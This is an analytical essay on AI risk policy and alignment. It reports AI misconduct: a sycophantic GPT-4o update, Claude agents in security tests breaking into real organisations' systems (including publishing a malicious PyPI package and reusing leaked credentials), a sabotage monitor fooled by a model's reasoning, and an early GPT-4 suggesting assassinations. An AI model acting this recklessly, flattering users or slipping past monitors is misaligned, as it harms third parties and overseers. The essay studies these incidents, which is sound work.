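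The US government was less consistent. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe an executive order in early June that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The administration banned Mythos in response to a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. If the ban was as broad as this account suggests, it also took the model away from the defenders who were using it to patch software.

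Such a ban could discourage developers from reporting what they find. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if a company noticed dangerous biological capabilities in its next model and had no duty to report them, its executives might hesitate to tell the administration. Developers would then again have a reason not to know about such dangers, an incentive Narayanan and Kapoor had described.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

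Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. They call the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands "nonproliferation", by analogy with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and other countries can match the leading models within months.

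Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar therefore expect restrictions to escalate. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and access to capable closed ones, and would need continuing authority over what companies may release. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort and leave a society that had relied on nonproliferation unprepared.

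Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They wrote before the June ban, which seems to meet all three criteria. The ban came within two weeks of a voluntary scheme, which looks like the escalation they feared, though the government then reversed the ban instead of going further. They still think voluntary testing before release could help if it gave defenders more time, and that limiting access to advanced systems might be useful in the short run.

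Their main historical evidence comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found vulnerabilities at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether language models, which build on decades of such tools, need a different response.

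Mythos suggests that the step was larger than this comparison implies. Defenders had used the older tools for years, yet Mythos still found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Narayanan and Kapoor found in 2024 that open models posed low marginal risk for vulnerability detection, but that finding was about the models of the time and can't safely be applied to models like Mythos. The broader lesson from fuzzers may still hold, because a model that finds a flaw can also help the software's owner fix it.

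But a fix protects an organisation only once someone installs it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for such organisations, and they want rewards for experts who find flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. The British finding that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks supports these proposals, but it also means that many organisations had neglected such practice. In 2024, O'Keefe argued in *Jural Networks* that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence, and a hospital that hasn't installed a patch is a plausible example.

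Biology is a harder case for the resilience view. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They would screen orders for synthetic biology products, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also support screening, surveillance for new pathogens and stockpiles of protective equipment. But they stress that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer to prepare than a software patch, and they call perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible". Having the company find the danger and give defenders a few weeks to prepare worked for Mythos, but it would therefore fail for a model that was equally good at designing pathogens.

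It doesn't follow that governments should choose nonproliferation. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, so withholding a closed model would not leave enough time to build biological defences from nothing. A government would have to restrict open models as well, possibly for years, or start on the defences before the dangerous model exists. Both pairs of authors favour starting now. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that the government should prepare tests for open models on the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards, so that officials have an alternative to an outright ban.

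Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US may not build this resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the federal government is good at this. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily. They also see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. This is hard to reconcile with their 2024 sequel, where they regretted that downstream defences impose great costs on the rest of society and argued that developers, who profit from AI's good uses, have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of its harmful ones. They knew of no legal way to make developers pay, and their 2026 essay doesn't propose one.

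Until someone builds and pays for these defences, model safeguards matter more for biology than for phishing. Email filters already exist and work regardless of which model wrote the message. Biological defences are slower to build and harder to make complete, so model safeguards that delay misuse by even a few months are valuable if governments use the time to prepare.

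## Accidents, autonomous agents and AI that pursues its own goals

Chatbots and software agents can do harm even when nobody misuses them. Narayanan and colleagues claimed in their title that model alignment protects people from such accidents. Since 2025, developers have documented several accidents that alignment did not prevent, and alignment training partly caused one of them.

### An update that tried too hard to please

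On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice, and it did this without anyone having to trick it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it also supported delusions.

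OpenAI had made several changes at once. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, but users also liked replies that were bad for them. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. So OpenAI was checking most carefully for misuse, which Narayanan and colleagues thought model alignment was least able to prevent.

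A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one such person, but there would be about 5,000 among 500 million users.

OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed, so it is hard to know how serious the accident was. The accident doesn't contradict the essay's claim about toxic text, but the title's claim about accidental harm in general is too broad. OpenAI limited the damage because it ran the model itself and could restore the old version within about a day.

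### Claude's break-ins during security tests

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

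All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left the internet open. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the classifiers that normally block help with hacking.

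Anthropic published its assessment in September and was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. The model had read a document saying that the fictional company's staff would install a particular software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. To publish a malicious package under that name, it needed an account, which required an email address. It first looked for a phone number so that it could get an email address, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter a security company's live database.

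Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model lost its intended target when the machine shut down. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet studied it as closely.

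Anthropic at first mostly blamed the test setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, before the Opus 4.6 incident came to light, called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped by itself.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They were reckless, and they interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence out of context, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the model admitted more often that it might be real, but went on attacking about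 as often. It abandoned its plan to upload the package only after receiving an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the decisions were closely related, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

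The company found no sign that the models hid what they did, coordinated with other agents or had goals beyond the exercise. These were accidents caused by excessive persistence, not attempts to seize power. But sealing off the tests would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

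### What would have prevented the break-ins

The incidents support the essay's doubts about relying on a purely technical remedy for autonomous agents. Anthropic and the company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed for months. Checking the connections, telling Claude which systems it could attack, and monitoring the tests as they ran could each have helped.

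But better alignment training would probably have helped too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks and earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company worried that this training might make the model lazy. Employees found the other version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

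In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In addition, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

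Written instructions, which the essay also counts as model alignment, were less dependable. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when they gave the reminder three turns earlier. An agent that works for many hours will usually be much further than three turns from its instructions.

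The essay was therefore right that technical methods alone would not be enough. But in this case the developer also had a promising technical method and chose not to use it, for reasons related to making a better product.

### The footnote on rogue AI

In their footnote on AI that goes rogue, seeks power or deceives people, Narayanan and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Rogue AI will never be more capable than people who use AI to do harm.
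2. Society will therefore have to prepare for well-resourced malicious people long before it has to prepare for rogue AI.
3. Model alignment will not protect society from those people.
4. So it doesn't matter whether model alignment would protect society from rogue AI.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made an earlier, more modest version of this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published in May 2023 after many AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help was likely to do any such harm much earlier than a rogue AI. They also worried that the regulations industry leaders were proposing would cement those leaders' power, but they still wanted society to take precautions against future risks where it could. The footnote goes further by treating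 alignment's effect on rogue AI as irrelevant.

The claim about capability is plausible as long as AI systems obey, because a person could ask a system to do anything it could do on its own, and could add money and a legal identity. But a person can't use the abilities of a system that disobeys them. The most capable systems also exist inside AI companies before any outsider can misuse them, and one of the Claude incidents involved an internal research model.

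Society may need to start preparing for rogue AI first, even if malicious people become dangerous sooner. Suppose malicious people will become a serious threat in five years, and defences against them take three years to build. Suppose rogue AI will become a threat in fifteen years, but preventing it takes twenty years of research. That research should already have begun, while work on the defences could wait two years. If rogue AI caused human extinction, there would be no second chance to get the timing right.

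The predicted order has held for cyberattacks so far, but the gap is only a few months. Anthropic reported a state-linked group's misuse of Claude in November 2025, and the earliest of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026. None of the models involved was rogue in the footnote's sense.

The argument's main weakness is the step from malicious people to rogue AI. Alignment fails against people determined to misuse a model because they can jailbreak or retrain it. When a developer wants its own model to behave, nobody is trying to undo the alignment, so it can still be useful against rogue AI.

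Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has this second problem in mind when he writes about alignment. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) defines alignment as building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. He worried that if companies used alignment mainly to make chatbots inoffensive, people who disliked those chatbots would turn against alignment itself. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar's evidence about jailbreaks and toxic text has little bearing on the problem Christiano describes.

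Casper, the lead author of the 2023 review of RLHF, agreed with Christiano about the backlash but denied that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications. The history of Mythos 5 supports Casper on the second point, because a decision about how pleasant a product was to use made the model more dangerous as an agent.

If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, the developer may still face an opponent of sorts. Anthropic expects this to make future models harder to check. The failure of refusals against hackers doesn't show whether alignment can succeed under those conditions, which remains an open question.

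### Whether the same defences work against both

The footnote's conclusion would be more reasonable if defences against malicious people also stopped misaligned AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they do. An attack on a power grid does the same damage whether a person or an AI system planned it, so a better-protected grid helps in both cases.

The Claude incidents offer some support. Anthropic later ran its misuse classifiers on records of the three incidents it had studied closely, and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour. The models mostly got in through weak passwords and other basic faults that ordinary security practice would have fixed.

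Other defences did worse. The system that leaked its credentials to Mythos 5 was a security scanner that had installed the package to check it for malware. Anthropic also tested a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

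That monitor was easy to fool, but it was not working against its owners. Defenders would be worse off if their own AI shared the attacker's misalignment. Organisations already use Claude Mythos to find and patch flaws in important software, and a misaligned model could leave some of them in place. A human criminal would have to deceive or break into the defender's system to get the same result. If the leading companies train their models in similar ways, many defenders could have this problem at once.

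In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise nonproliferation for relying on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. But defences are less spread out than they look if they all depend on a few companies' models. Resilience depends more on alignment as society uses more AI to defend itself.

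A sudden takeover by AI would be harder still to defend against. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses people in nearly all mental abilities. They argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because laws, monitoring and limited access can restrain people, but nothing could restrain an AGI that was already strong enough to overpower humanity and aimed to do so. They think society's resilience would matter more if people lost control gradually.

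This objection assumes that such a system is possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and expect people and organisations to remain mostly in control of advanced AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, not the 2023 one, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in its capabilities. If that forecast is right, defences built up gradually may come too late.

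### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Alignment might also make misuse worse. Guest and colleagues (2023) argue that aligning a model with its developer usually reduces both accidents and misuse, because most developers don't want their customers to build weapons. But if the person or government it is aligned with is malicious, better alignment makes the model more useful for causing harm. They call this the "bad principal problem" and give the example of a totalitarian government using obedient AI for mass surveillance.

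They also describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. A tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model may get something similar. As a defense against such a person, alignment training as a whole is worse than pointless, because it makes the model more useful to them.

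Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend this argument to AGI. A misaligned AGI might seize power itself, and whoever controls an aligned one might use it to seize power. They think many current alignment techniques, including RLHF, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, because without them a misuser could hardly get a system to carry out a long plan. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

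Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inescapable. A system could be aligned enough not to seize power without being obedient enough to help someone else do it. An AI with a stable aim of resisting misuse might refuse even its own developers. But developers also want to be able to correct a system's goals, and any means of doing so could also help a malicious person. They put more hope in measures that could reduce both risks, such as independent testing before release and less competition between developers.

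Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute is more pessimistic about alignment research. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever or whatever controlled it. Even if every leading company aligned its own systems, armies and criminals could adapt the same techniques to their own purposes. He also thinks alignment research hastens that danger by making AI more profitable, as RLHF did by making ChatGPT acceptable to the public.

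Narayanan and colleagues count this commercial success in RLHF's favour. It is hard to tell how much RLHF hastened more dangerous systems, since nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced without it. Nielsen wants more people to work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies, though he does not want developers to stop aligning their models. The essay recommended a similar approach to misuse. But Nielsen doubts that society can keep dealing with problems as they arise, because AI may make dangerous technologies available faster than institutions can adapt.
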